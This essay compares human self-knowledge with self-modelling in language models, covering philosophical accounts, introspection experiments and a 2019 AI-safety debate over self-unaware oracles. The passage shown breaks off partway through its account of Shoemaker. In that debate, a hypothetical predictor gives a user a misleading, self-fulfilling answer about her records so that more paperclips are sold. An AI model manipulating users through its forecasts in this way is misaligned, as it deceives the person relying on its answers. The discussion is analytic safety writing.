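# Self-knowledge in humans and learning systems: does it come for free, or must it be learned by observation?

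## What there is to know about oneself, and how one could come to know it

Self-knowledge, as philosophers use the term, is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions. People have a good deal of it, but it is uneven. If a colleague asks a woman whether she thinks it is raining, she can answer at once, and it would be odd for him to correct her. If he asks why she took her present job, she may answer just as readily that the work looked interesting, when the deciding factor was her interviewer's friendliness. If he asks what her neurons were doing while she made up her mind, she cannot answer unless she has studied neuroscience, and even then she can only describe what happens in brains generally.

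Questions about oneself can concern content (what one thinks or would do), process (how one arrived at it) or mechanism (the machinery that carries it out). The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson did much to discredit people's accounts of their own reasons, yet they still held that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out. Mechanism is the least accessible. Philosophers generally agree, for instance, that nobody can find out by introspection how the brain carries out the first stages of vision. Process is partly accessible. Wilson conceded in 2002 that when conscious thinking causes a response, people have special access to that cause.

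What seems special about self-knowledge is usually called privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides this into two claims, that self-knowledge is especially secure and that one gets it by a method nobody else can use. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) keeps "privileged" for the security and calls the method "peculiar". One can have such a method without the security, as an analogy from the philosopher Crispin Wright shows. A person looking into a kaleidoscope has a view that no one else in the room has, but she may be colour-blind, and a bystander who knows how the toy works may be better able to tell that the pattern has six-fold rather than eight-fold symmetry. To keep the two claims apart, introspection here means learning about one's own current states by a route that others do not have, and privileged access means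 an actual advantage in knowing them over an outsider who has the same public evidence.

### Four accounts

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Boghossian asked how anyone could know her own beliefs and desires. He considered whether this knowledge could be based on inner observation, inference, or nothing at all, and found none of these options satisfactory. Wanting lemonade is partly a disposition to go to the refrigerator when one thinks there is some inside, and inner observation does not reveal such a disposition. Knowledge based on inference, or on nothing, would not give truly privileged access. Most of the main accounts of self-knowledge defend one of these three options.

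According to inner-sense accounts, people know their own minds by a kind of observation. A dedicated monitoring process detects one's mental states, somewhat as the eyes detect objects; David Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process in the brain". Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, proposed a version specific enough to build. They assume that the mind stores its beliefs in a "belief box". Their Monitoring Mechanism copies an item from the box, say "it is raining", adds "I believe that" to the front, and puts the result back as a new belief. Such a device "would be trivial to implement", they wrote in a 2003 passage reproduced in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Alvin Goldman objected that they had left out the hard part, which is how the mechanism distinguishes a belief from a desire, or a firm belief from a faint one. If the account is right, the ability to know the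 content of one's mental states is built in. It can also be lost while the beliefs themselves remain intact, and Nichols and Stich think this happens in schizophrenia.

On inferential accounts, we know our own minds largely as we know other people's, by interpreting evidence. In the simplest version, a man learns that he likes Thai food by noticing that he keeps driving across town to get it. The psychologist Daryl Bem came closest to holding this version. Gilbert Ryle, in 1949, thought that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree. We have more evidence about ourselves because we are always present to observe and can also overhear our own silent speech. Peter Carruthers has a similar, more recent theory, in which we use a single mind-reading faculty to understand both other people and ourselves. On all these accounts, self-knowledge must be acquired and is only as good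 as the evidence and interpretation behind it. They have difficulty explaining how a person lying still in a dark room knows that she is thinking about dinner. Ryle himself allowed for twinges and silent soliloquies that don't show in outward behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection concludes that the view that we know ourselves and others in exactly the same way is probably impossible to sustain.

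Sydney Shoemaker's constitutive account is the closest to Boghossian's "nothing". Shoemaker held that when a rational thinker has the concept of belief, believing that it is raining already includes believing that one believes it, so there is no separate state for a scanner to produce or for evidence to support. His argument was that a rational person could not be blind to her own beliefs. If he is right, she may well have to acquire the concept of belief, but she needs no further step to know what she believes. The account depends on a demanding notion of rationality, and Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam have doubted that humans meet standards of that kind.

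Transparency accounts start from Gareth Evans's remark that a person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe p. Following the rule produces a true belief about oneself even when p is false, because one can follow it only by taking p to be true, and to take p to be true is to believe it. This holds even though the rule looks like a bad inference, since many things are true that one does not believe. The rule works only for oneself, because the fact that it is raining is poor evidence that the neighbours believe it is. On this account, self-knowledge is partly free, because the thinker needs no evidence about herself, and partly acquired, because she needs a view about whether p is true.

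The accounts may not all be rivals. Pluralists such as Eric Schwitzgebel think people use many methods, depending on the mental state and the occasion. The accounts best explain how people know the content of their attitudes. The woman can learn what she believes about the rain by considering whether it is raining, but she cannot learn why she took the job by a similar look at the world. Few philosophers now hold that privileged access is mainly to the causes of one's attitudes and actions.

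### What "for free" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from different senses of "free". On Shoemaker's view, rationality guarantees self-knowledge, so nothing could be a rational thinker with the concept of belief and still lack it. This claim is very strong, and one clear counterexample would refute it. A weaker claim is that self-knowledge is built in. Evolution or an engineer has supplied a part that delivers it without effort from the thinker, but a different design could have left that part out.

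Self-knowledge might also arise as a by-product of training for something else. It would still be acquired, since the system lacked it at the start, but nobody would have set out to teach it. Carruthers supposes something similar about humans, with natural selection in place of training. On his account, the mind-reading faculty evolved for dealing with other people, and people only later turned it on themselves.

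Another kind of self-knowledge needs no evidence. The purest case is the thought "I am thinking", because thinking it makes it true. Evans's procedure is a less pure case, because it requires evidence, though not about the thinker.

Establishing one of these does not establish the others. For example, a built-in scanner may still have to collect information every time it runs, and a system that learned facts about itself in training may later state them without checking anything.

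### How developers make a language model

The by-product sense matters a great deal for language models, because they are trained for something other than self-knowledge. A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To produce writing, the program picks a next word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. A setting called temperature affects which word it picks. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely word, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely words more often.

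People write the source code by hand. It is the human-readable program that defines the network and the procedure for training it. Grammar and facts about Paris end up in the weights, not in the source code. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the network turns text into probabilities. They begin as random values. During training, the program feeds in a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made that word more likely. It adjusts each weight accordingly and moves on to the next passage. After an enormous number of these steps, the network predicts text well. Developers usually then fine-tune the network, which means training the same weights further on a narrower set of examples, such as good replies to users' questions.

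A trained network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The network computes new activations for each piece of text, using the same weights in every conversation.

The distinction between content, process and mechanism roughly carries over to language models. The answer a model would give is content, the activations that lead to it are process, and the weights and source code are mechanism. A network runs on its weights, much as the woman runs on her neurons, but nothing in ordinary training gives it those weights to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, contrasts language models with older rule-based systems, which could display the rule they had just executed. A language model has no such rule to display, but its training text is full of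 people describing their own minds and, increasingly, describing language models.

### Why a correct self-report proves little

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described brainstorming, imagery, revision and, finally, reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They attributed the whole account to imitation of human writers. The true parts of the account are no better as evidence of introspection. For example, the model correctly said that the poem was in rhyming couplets, but anyone could have learned that by reading the poem.

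A correct self-description may also be common knowledge. The woman is right that her neurons pass signals to one another, but she learned that from a textbook and would say the same of her neighbour. A model whose output describes it as a neural network trained on text may be right for the same reason. A self-report is faithful if it matches how the system in fact behaves or decides, and grounded if the state or process it describes caused it. A man who says he remembers the start of a list better than the middle, because he has read that people do, gives a faithful report that is not grounded.

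Even a report caused by the state it describes need not involve privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature of an earlier Gemini model low and asked whether it was low or high. The model answered correctly, citing the consistency of its recent replies. At a high setting, it did not answer accurately. They counted the success as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting had shaped the text and the text had shaped the report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues objected that an outsider could prompt the model and infer the temperature just as well, with no more computation. Their tests support this objection. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises them, the model's reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, and a different model given the same prompt and text could also infer the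 temperature.

A self-other comparison tests whether a subject knows itself better than an observer with equal evidence does. Bem ran a version on people in the 1960s. He gave observers a detailed description of a psychology experiment and asked them to estimate a participant's attitudes. Their estimates were close to what the participants had reported about their own attitudes.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that seemed to show models reading their own activations. Ji-An's group recorded a model's activations as it processed short descriptions of everyday conduct, then used those activations to sort the descriptions into two groups. They showed the model some sorted examples and had it sort new ones, which it did with considerable success. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the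 same number of examples. The classifier saw only the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them, yet it matched or beat the model. When Singh and colleagues instead grouped the descriptions by an arbitrary feature of the activations, unrelated to what the descriptions meant, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common group.

A tie between a model and an outside observer shows only that the task can be done without privileged access to the model's states, not that the model lacks such access. The choice of observer also matters, because any subject will seem to have privileged access when compared with a weak observer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from the published results as a whole that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

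A subject that predicts its own behavior better than an observer does may still not be introspecting at that moment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "introspection" only for access to internal states, and prefers "self-modeling" for the ability to state correctly how one would respond in a given situation. A self-model, in this sense, is information a system has about itself and can use to answer questions about itself or predict its own behavior. That information could have come from the training text, fine-tuning, the system's own earlier output or some inward route, and the answers alone may not show which.

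## A 2019 dispute: would a trained predictor have a model of itself?

In 2019, contributors to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety, disagreed over whether a machine trained only to predict would develop a model of itself. They ran no experiments and argued from how training works, often with GPT-2 in mind, a language model that OpenAI released that year. The question mattered for safety because a predictor with no information about its own influence on the world could not plan to use that influence, so its users would have less reason to fear manipulative answers.

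### An oracle with no "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed building such a predictor on purpose. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. His would take in something like the whole internet and learn to fill in hidden parts of it. In doing so, it would build a world-model, an internal store of information about what exists and what tends to follow what. He called the system self-unaware if its world-model did not distinguish the system, its parts or its effects from everything else. To find a cure for cancer, the operators would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and then test the treatment it describes.

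Such an oracle could still learn facts about itself. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and the newspapers report its cancer cure. If it keeps reading the news, its world-model will gain an entry for a famous oracle in Mexico. It might even read its own source code. Byrnes expected it to handle these facts exactly as it handles facts about anything else, and never to conclude that the oracle in Mexico is "me". He argued that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view, and compared this to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is".

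This is plausible as a point about logic. A hospital patient who has lost her memory can read a full list of who is in which room and still not know which name is hers. But training works by adjusting weights and keeping the adjustments that improve prediction, not by deduction. If linking the oracle in Mexico to the system's own outputs improves prediction, training can produce the link whether or not it follows from the data.

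A commenter on the post objected that anyone predicting the world does better if they know that they affect it, so at least two of Byrnes's three examples could well develop self-models. These were a descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, which sounded to the commenter like a description of humans. The third example was an idealised computer of unlimited power that searches for the simplest program able to predict the data. Byrnes had thought it obvious that this computer would form no belief about itself. He then corrected this, saying that what matters is whether the program it selects has a self-model, which is not obvious. He still hoped that engineers could design the world-model to exclude self-knowledge, perhaps by labelling some variables as self-knowledge and stopping them from mixing with the rest. The commenter replied that nobody knew how to do that.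 Within weeks Byrnes had replaced the proposal with a new post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and he later added a note there that he was no longer excited about the direction.

### Maxwell's predictor

In October, John Maxwell (2019) suggested in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that ordinary training produces self-unawareness without any special design. The Predict-O-Matic is a fictional forecasting machine from a story by Abram Demski, who also joined the discussion. Maxwell called current learning algorithms "dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from the physical world. Such an algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. The Predict-O-Matic's world-model might come to include a machine of that name with a good forecasting record, but the Predict-O-Matic would model that machine in the same way as everything else. Maxwell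 suspected that it would take extra code to give the machine an "ego", his term for a special place in its own world-model.

He also described a regress that arises when the machine's next forecast matters to the question it is working on. To predict that forecast in detail, the machine has to simulate itself, and the simulated machine has to do the same, without end. Unless something stops the regress, the machine never answers. If something does, it has to rely on a coarse model of itself, such as a record of how its past forecasts turned out, which a journalist could also compile. Maxwell argued that the machine also can't look up the forecast it is about to make, because it has not made it yet. Demski agreed only in part, because he thought a predictor might become regular enough to make good, though imperfect, guesses about its own next output.

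Maxwell argued in a comment that a learned model does not understand its own code "for free", just as people do not automatically know how brains work, although they are brains. People learn about themselves basically the way they learn about anything else, by observation, and Maxwell thought the Predict-O-Matic would do the same.

### The argument from simplicity

Evan Hubinger, who wrote under the name evhub, objected to the comparison with neuroscience. He replied that people have poor models of their brains but very good models of themselves, and that they identify those models with their own actions. Maxwell answered that this identification may be a product of evolution and not necessary for thinking. People who meditate or take psychedelic drugs sometimes report that their sense of self dissolves. The ordinary sense of self also includes the whole body, even parts that do no thinking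 but matter for survival.

Hubinger's main argument, which did not depend on human psychology, concerned the case where the training data contain so much information about the predictor that the network has to model it in order to predict well. The network already contains the information it needs about how the predictor reaches its forecasts, because it is the predictor, and its weights carry out the forecasting. A separate self-model would duplicate much of that information. Training favours simple functions, so Hubinger expected the network to use the same machinery to make forecasts and to work out what the Predict-O-Matic will forecast. That shared machinery would amount to the "ego" without any engineer having to add it.

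Maxwell agreed that training mostly favours simplicity, but he could not see where the duplicate was. Training data are rarely about the model that learns from them, and he thought the prediction machinery was code, which training does not try to shorten. Hubinger replied that training simplifies the model, not the data. In GPT-2, engineers specify only the general kind of network. Everything about how it makes its predictions comes from training, so the prediction machinery is part of the model. Hubinger was right about this, so a predictor could know nothing about its source code and still hold plenty of information about how it makes forecasts. He also asked why a predictor would build any self-model, dualist or not, if the data contain nothing about it.

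Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on that condition. A model's description length is the amount of information needed to specify what it does. This differs from its size on disk, which is the same for any network of a given design, however much it has learned. Suppose the prediction machinery takes 1,000 units to describe and knowledge of the outside world takes 4,000. A separate self-model, which describes the prediction machinery again in slightly less detail, adds 900. A shared self-model adds only 50, to link the world-model's entry on the Predict-O-Matic to the machinery already in place.

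Length alone does not determine which model training will favour, because the shortest possible model predicts nothing. The comparison must also count the units needed to correct each model's predictions until they match the data. If the data have nothing to do with the predictor, corrections take 2,000 units with or without a self-model. If the data depend on what the predictor does, corrections take 3,500 units without a self-model and 2,000 with one.

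| Invented figures | Length of model | Total, data unrelated to the predictor | Total, data that depend on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-model | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| Separate self-model | 5,900 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| Shared self-model | 5,050 | 7,050 | 7,050 |

When the data are unrelated to the predictor, the model without a self-model has the lowest total, because even a link that adds only 50 units saves no corrections. When the data depend on the predictor, the model with a shared self-model has by far the lowest total. On these figures, a shared self-model lowers the total once it saves more than 50 units of corrections, while a separate one has to save more than 900. If sharing adds so little, a self-model becomes worth having with much less evidence than it would need in Maxwell's picture, though it still needs some.

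The argument's weak point is its assumption that sharing adds few units. Maxwell gave the example of someone who keeps seeing a stapler in different places around an office. She can work out that there is only one stapler, which people keep moving, but only because she sees a stapler each time. He suggested that the predictor's own machinery might never appear to it as a thing, and might be more like the water one swims in. If the link therefore takes 1,000 units instead of 50, the shared model's total rises to 8,000, which is more than the separate copy's. A crude rule could have a lower total than either. "Its forecasts usually come true" might take 20 units, and its total would be the lowest if it left fewer than 880 of the 1,500 extra units of corrections. Such a rule would be the coarse, outside view that Maxwell expected.

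The condition about the data is also harder to meet than it looks. A language model's training text now contains a lot about language models, but people wrote most of it before that particular model existed. Training on such text rewards the model for having information about language models in general, but cannot reward it for having information about how it will itself answer, unless its developers add text that it produced or helped to bring about.

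### A compression program and some hidden weights

Maxwell proposed two tests of the idea that a system's own machinery is easy for it to model. The first used zip, a program that makes files smaller by finding patterns in them. Zip looks for repetition in its own source code just as it does in any other file. Maxwell argued that, by Hubinger's reasoning, it should instead compress that code into very few bytes, because it "already knows about itself". A programmer can write a program that contains its own text, but zip does not gain a copy of its code just by running.

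The example refutes the broad claim that a system gains usable information about a process by running it. It counts less against Hubinger's argument, because zip is not trained and has no world-model that could contain a second description of itself. A preference for simplicity would therefore have nothing to merge.

The other test comes closer. It hides some of the weights in one layer of a trained network and has the network predict them from the rest of the layer. Maxwell expected the network to do terribly because it had never trained on that task. Hubinger accepted this but thought it was the wrong task. He answered that a model may not understand its own weights, but it does understand its own predictive process and therefore its own output, so it has no reason to encode that information again. He had dropped the claim that a model knows its own mechanism, while still holding that it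 knows its process and content.

Maxwell had already accepted part of the claim about content. He agreed that a network trained on labels it produced itself would learn to predict them very easily, but he did not think this would make it aware of itself as an entity. When Maxwell suggested that he and Hubinger now agreed, Hubinger said they did not, because he still thought the pressure towards simplicity would rule out a dualist model.

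The claim about process is much harder to accept. A pocket calculator contains everything about how it adds, but it has no self-model, because it cannot answer questions about how it adds. Hubinger's argument shows that a network already contains the raw material for a self-model, but not that any part of the network can use it. Another, practical obstacle is that each input passes through a fixed number of layers, so the network cannot run its entire process within one pass and still have layers left to use the result. It would have to use a shortened version of the process, or write out its answer and read it back.

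Maxwell also thought that the ability to introspect might well not grow with general intelligence. Some algorithms already outperformed humans in certain ways, he said, but he knew of none that had begun to introspect unprompted. That was a fair account in 2019, though researchers have since found some self-reports that appear without training. A participant in the discussion replied that a system that finds deep patterns in the world, and is aware of itself at all, would sooner or later notice that its own processing resembles people's thoughts, much as physicists noticed that planets and apples obey the same law.

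### When predictions change the data

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the data need not be fixed in advance, as they have been so far. Suppose engineers let a predictor forecast real events and, after seeing what happens, adjust its weights according to how wrong it was. If people act on the forecasts, the forecasts affect the outcomes they are scored against. A predictor that accounts for this influence will then make fewer errors, so training will favour it.

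Maxwell gave the example of a stock analyst who believes a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month. If she publishes this, investors may sell and the price may fall, making her wrong. To account for that influence, she has to find a forecast that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell called such a forecast a fixed point and thought searching for one would take extra machinery. Finnveden thought training on real outcomes could produce that machinery by trial and error.

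The two were describing different kinds of training. Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed set of examples would end up "pretty dualistic". Maxwell said that training with live feedback sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and that he had not meant to cover it. But Finnveden doubted that developers would always notice the difference. They might believe they were training a pure predictor while its forecasts were already changing the data. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) raised a similar worry about any oracle scored on accuracy, since it can improve its score by giving answers that make the world more predictable.

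Finnveden's argument gives the best reason to expect a self-model from training alone, but a predictor can settle on self-fulfilling forecasts without having one. Vanessa Kosoy gave a small example. Each round, a machine predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine knows nothing of this influence. It assumes that A has some fixed probability, estimates that probability from past rounds, and predicts A and B in the estimated proportions. Let *f* be the share of rounds in which it predicts B. The share of rounds in which B happens is then

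*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*),

which is more than *f* whenever *f* is below 1. If the machine predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so its estimate for B goes up, it predicts B more often, and B happens more often still. In the end it always predicts B and is always right. An onlooker might credit it with a shrewd grasp of its own power, when all it has done is count.

Maxwell returned to this theme later in the year in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. He suggested that two predictors with no information about themselves could still drift towards a fixed point if each received the other's forecasts. He gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, who had argued that even a coarse, third-person self-model could do harm. In Bunthut's example, the predictor models a metal box on the user's desk that makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the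 most paperclips. The box is the predictor, but the predictor doesn't have to identify the box as itself. When the user asks whether her digital records will survive for a century, the predictor works out that the box's answer would be "probably not", because she would then buy paper and paperclips. The predictor gives that answer and it comes true, so its description of the box is correct.

### What was left to experiment

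Byrnes had noted in July that the real neocortex is not confined to third-person information, since it can learn about itself by moving muscles and observing the consequences. A four-legged robot built in 2006 by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson learned about its body in this way, without starting from a description of how its parts fitted together. It moved its motors, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of its body that could explain the readings. Then it picked a movement for which the models predicted different results, carried it out, and used the result to improve them. It used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found another gait. The robot gained this self-knowledge by observation, as Maxwell would have expected, but it could choose what to try next. Michael Timothy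 Bennett considers the difference between acting and watching basic to having a self at all, and his simplest kind of self distinguishes a learner's own interventions from what it merely observes.

A predictor trained on fixed text has nothing like the robot's tilt readings. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) cites the 2006 robot among machines that learn predictive models of their own structure, and tries to give language models a comparable sense. In some of these models, certain layers each contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. Geiping asks a model which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Anyone with access to the activations can check the answer, but it does not appear in the text, and for one of the models a random guess would have only a 1 in 256 chance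 of being right.

This is as close as anyone has come to Maxwell's hidden-weights test, although its questions are about activations, and so about process, whereas Maxwell asked about mechanism. Geiping starts from a premise that favours Maxwell, that a model cannot report its internal states accurately because ordinary training never shows them to it. But after training on such questions, models learned to report their routing and their uncertainty about the next word, without losing other abilities. Geiping takes the correct answers from the model's current weights as training proceeds, because answers recorded earlier would describe an earlier version of the network and push the model towards guessing from the text. So the information was accessible, as Hubinger had said, but the models could report it only after training aimed at it.

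Testing Hubinger's claim about outputs calls for comparing how well a model predicts its own answers with how well another predictor does. Even if the model does better, it might be relying on a separate store of facts about itself. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning the model to behave differently, without describing the change to it, and then asking it to predict its behaviour again. If the self-model shares the machinery that produces the behaviour, its predictions should change along with the behaviour. If the self-model is a separate store, its predictions should still match the old behaviour.

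## A rational person who could not tell what he believes: Shoemaker's thought experiment

Experiments can show whether a particular system has information about itself. Sydney Shoemaker instead used a thought experiment to argue that a rational person who has the concept of belief could not lack the ability to know what he believes. If he was right, this ability necessarily comes with rationality and the concept of belief, and does not have to be learned separately by observation.

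At the start of *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II* (1996), Shoemaker describes two opposing views and seeks a position between them. On the view he calls Cartesian, the mind is transparent to itself, so people are aware of every mental state they have. On the opposite view, mental states are as independent of our knowledge of them as physical objects are of our seeing them. The inner-sense account depends on this second view, which Shoemaker argued against with his thought experiment.

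### George

A blind man can be as intelligent as anyone else and can understand what sight is. He lacks only a mechanism for detecting part of his surroundings. If people know their own minds through an inner sense, somebody could likewise lack that sense and still reason perfectly well. Shoemaker called such a person self-blind and imagined one named George. George has normal intelligence and rationality and understands what a belief is, but he can find out about his own beliefs only as other people might, by watching his behaviour or studying his brain. He has no introspective access to his beliefs at all, which sets him apart from someone with occasional lapses. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) points out that Shoemaker accepted that lapses occur, as when a wounded soldier does not notice his pain until the battle is over.

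George looks out of the window and says that it is raining. When a friend asks whether he believes it, he has to check whether he has picked up his umbrella. One might therefore expect him to give himself away eventually by saying, "It is raining but I don't believe it is."

Sentences like this are the subject of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Both halves can be true at once, since it often rains without a given person believing it. George's friend could say, "It is raining but he doesn't believe it," and George could say the next day, "It was raining but I didn't believe it." But George cannot sensibly say it of himself now, because in asserting that it is raining he presents himself as believing it, and he then denies that he does.

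Shoemaker thought George could work this out for himself, because he knows what assertions and beliefs are. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, a teaching handout, lay out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people know their beliefs by an inner sense, a person could lack that sense and still be rational, so George is possible.
2. George is rational and understands belief, so he can see that "It is raining but I don't believe it is" makes no sense as an assertion. He avoids saying it.
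3. He can also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. Nothing he says or does will then reveal that he lacks ordinary self-knowledge.
5. If George could be self-blind all the same, self-blindness might be the normal human condition, which is absurd.
6. So George is impossible, and people do not know their beliefs by an inner sense.

Shoemaker's own explanation was the constitutive account. In his 2009 version, a person's belief that she believes it is raining consists of her belief that it is raining, her rationality, and her grasp of the concept of belief. So nobody can falsely believe that she believes something. Suppose a therapist persuades a woman that she believes her mother is dishonest, while she goes on trusting her mother with her savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to show that people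 can be wrong about their own attitudes. Shoemaker would have to say that the woman now has two contradictory beliefs about her mother. This is hard to accept if only what she says about herself has changed.

### Whether George would give himself away

Step 4 fails if George could have good evidence for both halves of Moore's sentence. Byrne and Paul describe such a case. George's cat has come indoors soaking wet and the forecast was for rain, so he has good evidence that it is raining. But he notices that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. If he saw a neighbour do this, he would conclude that she didn't believe it was raining. He should apparently conclude the same about himself, and he will be puzzled in a way that a normal person would not be.

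Shoemaker had considered this objection in general terms and replied that George's evidence about what he believes must include the fact that he has strong evidence of rain. Someone who has that evidence and still leaves without an umbrella has probably just mislaid the umbrella. Byrne and Paul answer that to have the evidence, George must at least believe that the cat came in wet. He can therefore use it as evidence about himself only if he already knows one of his own beliefs, which his self-blindness was supposed to rule out. Byrne and Paul seem to be right about this, but George has a better reply. He can ignore the umbrella and answer by considering the weather, as step 3 recommends. Whether that would be rational depends on how good the method is, which Byrne's rule, discussed below, helps to assess.

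### Acting like someone who knows

George's behaviour may never reveal that he lacks self-knowledge, but Byrne and Paul ask why Shoemaker has not just described a way of faking it. Shoemaker was no behaviourist, so he could not say that knowing one's mind is just acting as if one does. But he wrote that he was tempted to infer that a creature has self-knowledge when everything is "as if" it does. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a seminar handout, questions this inference because people sometimes confabulate, and others habitually defer to what they say about themselves.

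Shoemaker also argued that a self-blind person could not tell others what he believed, and so could not cooperate with them. According to Winokur (2022), Charles Siewert wondered whether rational animals might show their attitudes to one another clearly enough to cooperate without representing their own minds. A dog that whines at the door gets let out, whether or not it has thoughts about what it wants.

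Still, most people would call George's answers knowledge, because they are true, he has a good reason for giving them, and he can use them to make plans. So "faking" is the wrong word for what he does.

Amy Kind's objection is more effective because it allows that George could know what he believes. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), she argues that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. In her view, third-person evidence available to a self-blind man can explain how he handles Moore's paradox. George could then know his own beliefs and still be self-blind, much as a blind woman can know that a lamp is on by feeling its heat. Kind also points out that even if every rational person must be aware of her own beliefs, she could be aware of them through an inner sense.

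Byrne and Paul add a comparison with people who have red-green colour blindness. They use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so well that they usually don't realise they have the condition until someone tests them. Nobody concludes from this that normal colour vision does not exist. Rational people might likewise have George's reasoning as a backup to an inner sense.

These objections block step 6, but they all leave George able to say correctly what he believes without an inner sense. The MIT handout suggests that the argument may therefore show that ordinary self-knowledge requires no privileged method. That conclusion would fit Ryle's or Carruthers's view better than Shoemaker's.

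### What he believes and why he believes it

The argument does not address the causes of George's beliefs or choices. A person can sensibly say "I took this job and I don't know why," whereas "It is raining but I don't believe it" is absurd. The woman whose interviewer won her over can be rational, have every relevant concept and still be wrong about what led to her choice.

A defender of Shoemaker might reply that rationality also requires knowing what caused one's beliefs. Shoemaker argued that a person must know what she believes to remove inconsistencies among her beliefs rationally. By the same reasoning, one could argue that a woman who learns that the forecast she read was for another city needs to know which of her beliefs rested on it. One objection, which the MIT handout raises against the original argument, is that the mind could make such corrections automatically. The handout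 also includes the reply that some corrections require deliberate action, such as running another experiment, which makes sense only if the person knows that her beliefs conflict.

This reply works for the original argument but not for the extension. To settle a conflict between the forecast and a dry pavement, the woman needs to know that she is inclined to believe both that it is raining and that it is not, but she does not need to know what first made her trust the forecast. The philosopher Sophie Keeling takes the fact that people invent reasons for their attitudes as a sign that they feel obliged, as rational agents, to know their reasons. But people who have to invent a reason have not met that obligation, and experiments on choice suggest that people often invent reasons.

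The argument is also harder to apply to states other than belief. For desire, "Please close the window, but I don't want you to" does sound like one of Moore's sentences. For pain, Shoemaker instead thought it absurd that George would take aspirin without grasping that he was in pain and would be a stranger to himself. The MIT handout questions whether this is absurd, and notes that doctors call one condition "chronic insensitivity to pain", not "chronic painlessness". Shoemaker also denied that someone could carry out a rational plan while professing to have no introspective knowledge of what he was doing. The handout cites apparent counterexamples such as alien hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand makes purposeful movements that the patient does not feel she is making.

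### Rational agents and people

Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam object that accounts like Shoemaker's describe a creature more rational than any human. Cassam, who wrote *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, thinks that even knowing one's own pains can take mental effort.

Their objection is strongest against philosophers who have built on Shoemaker's idea. Declan Smithies holds that a rational thinker knows all of her beliefs, because otherwise she risks Moore's absurdity. To explain how this is possible, he defines believing something as being disposed to judge it true when one consciously considers it. A man might judge, whenever he thinks about it, that his bank is safe, but move his money out at the first rumour of trouble. On Smithies's definition, he believes the bank is safe and can easily find out that he does. On a more usual definition, what he does with his money also counts, so he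 could be quite wrong about what he believes. A commentator in a *Book Symposium* (2021) on Smithies's work argues more generally that his definition does not explain how people know their beliefs in the usual sense, or whether they generally do.

Cassam's objection is weaker against Shoemaker's original argument, which required only "normal intelligence, rationality, and conceptual capacity". Ordinary people notice that something is wrong with Moore's sentence, and they have no trouble with step 3. So the objection does not affect the modest claim that ordinary people can say what they believe about a question they are considering. It does count against the claim that believing something already includes knowing that one believes it, because that claim covers beliefs a person has never stopped to consider, and people are often not rational enough for the claim to apply.

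### Looking at the weather to learn one's own mind

Step 3 is in effect Evans's procedure. When a woman is asked whether she expects a third world war, she thinks about armies and treaties rather than about herself. Byrne's rule for this procedure is "if p, believe that you believe p".

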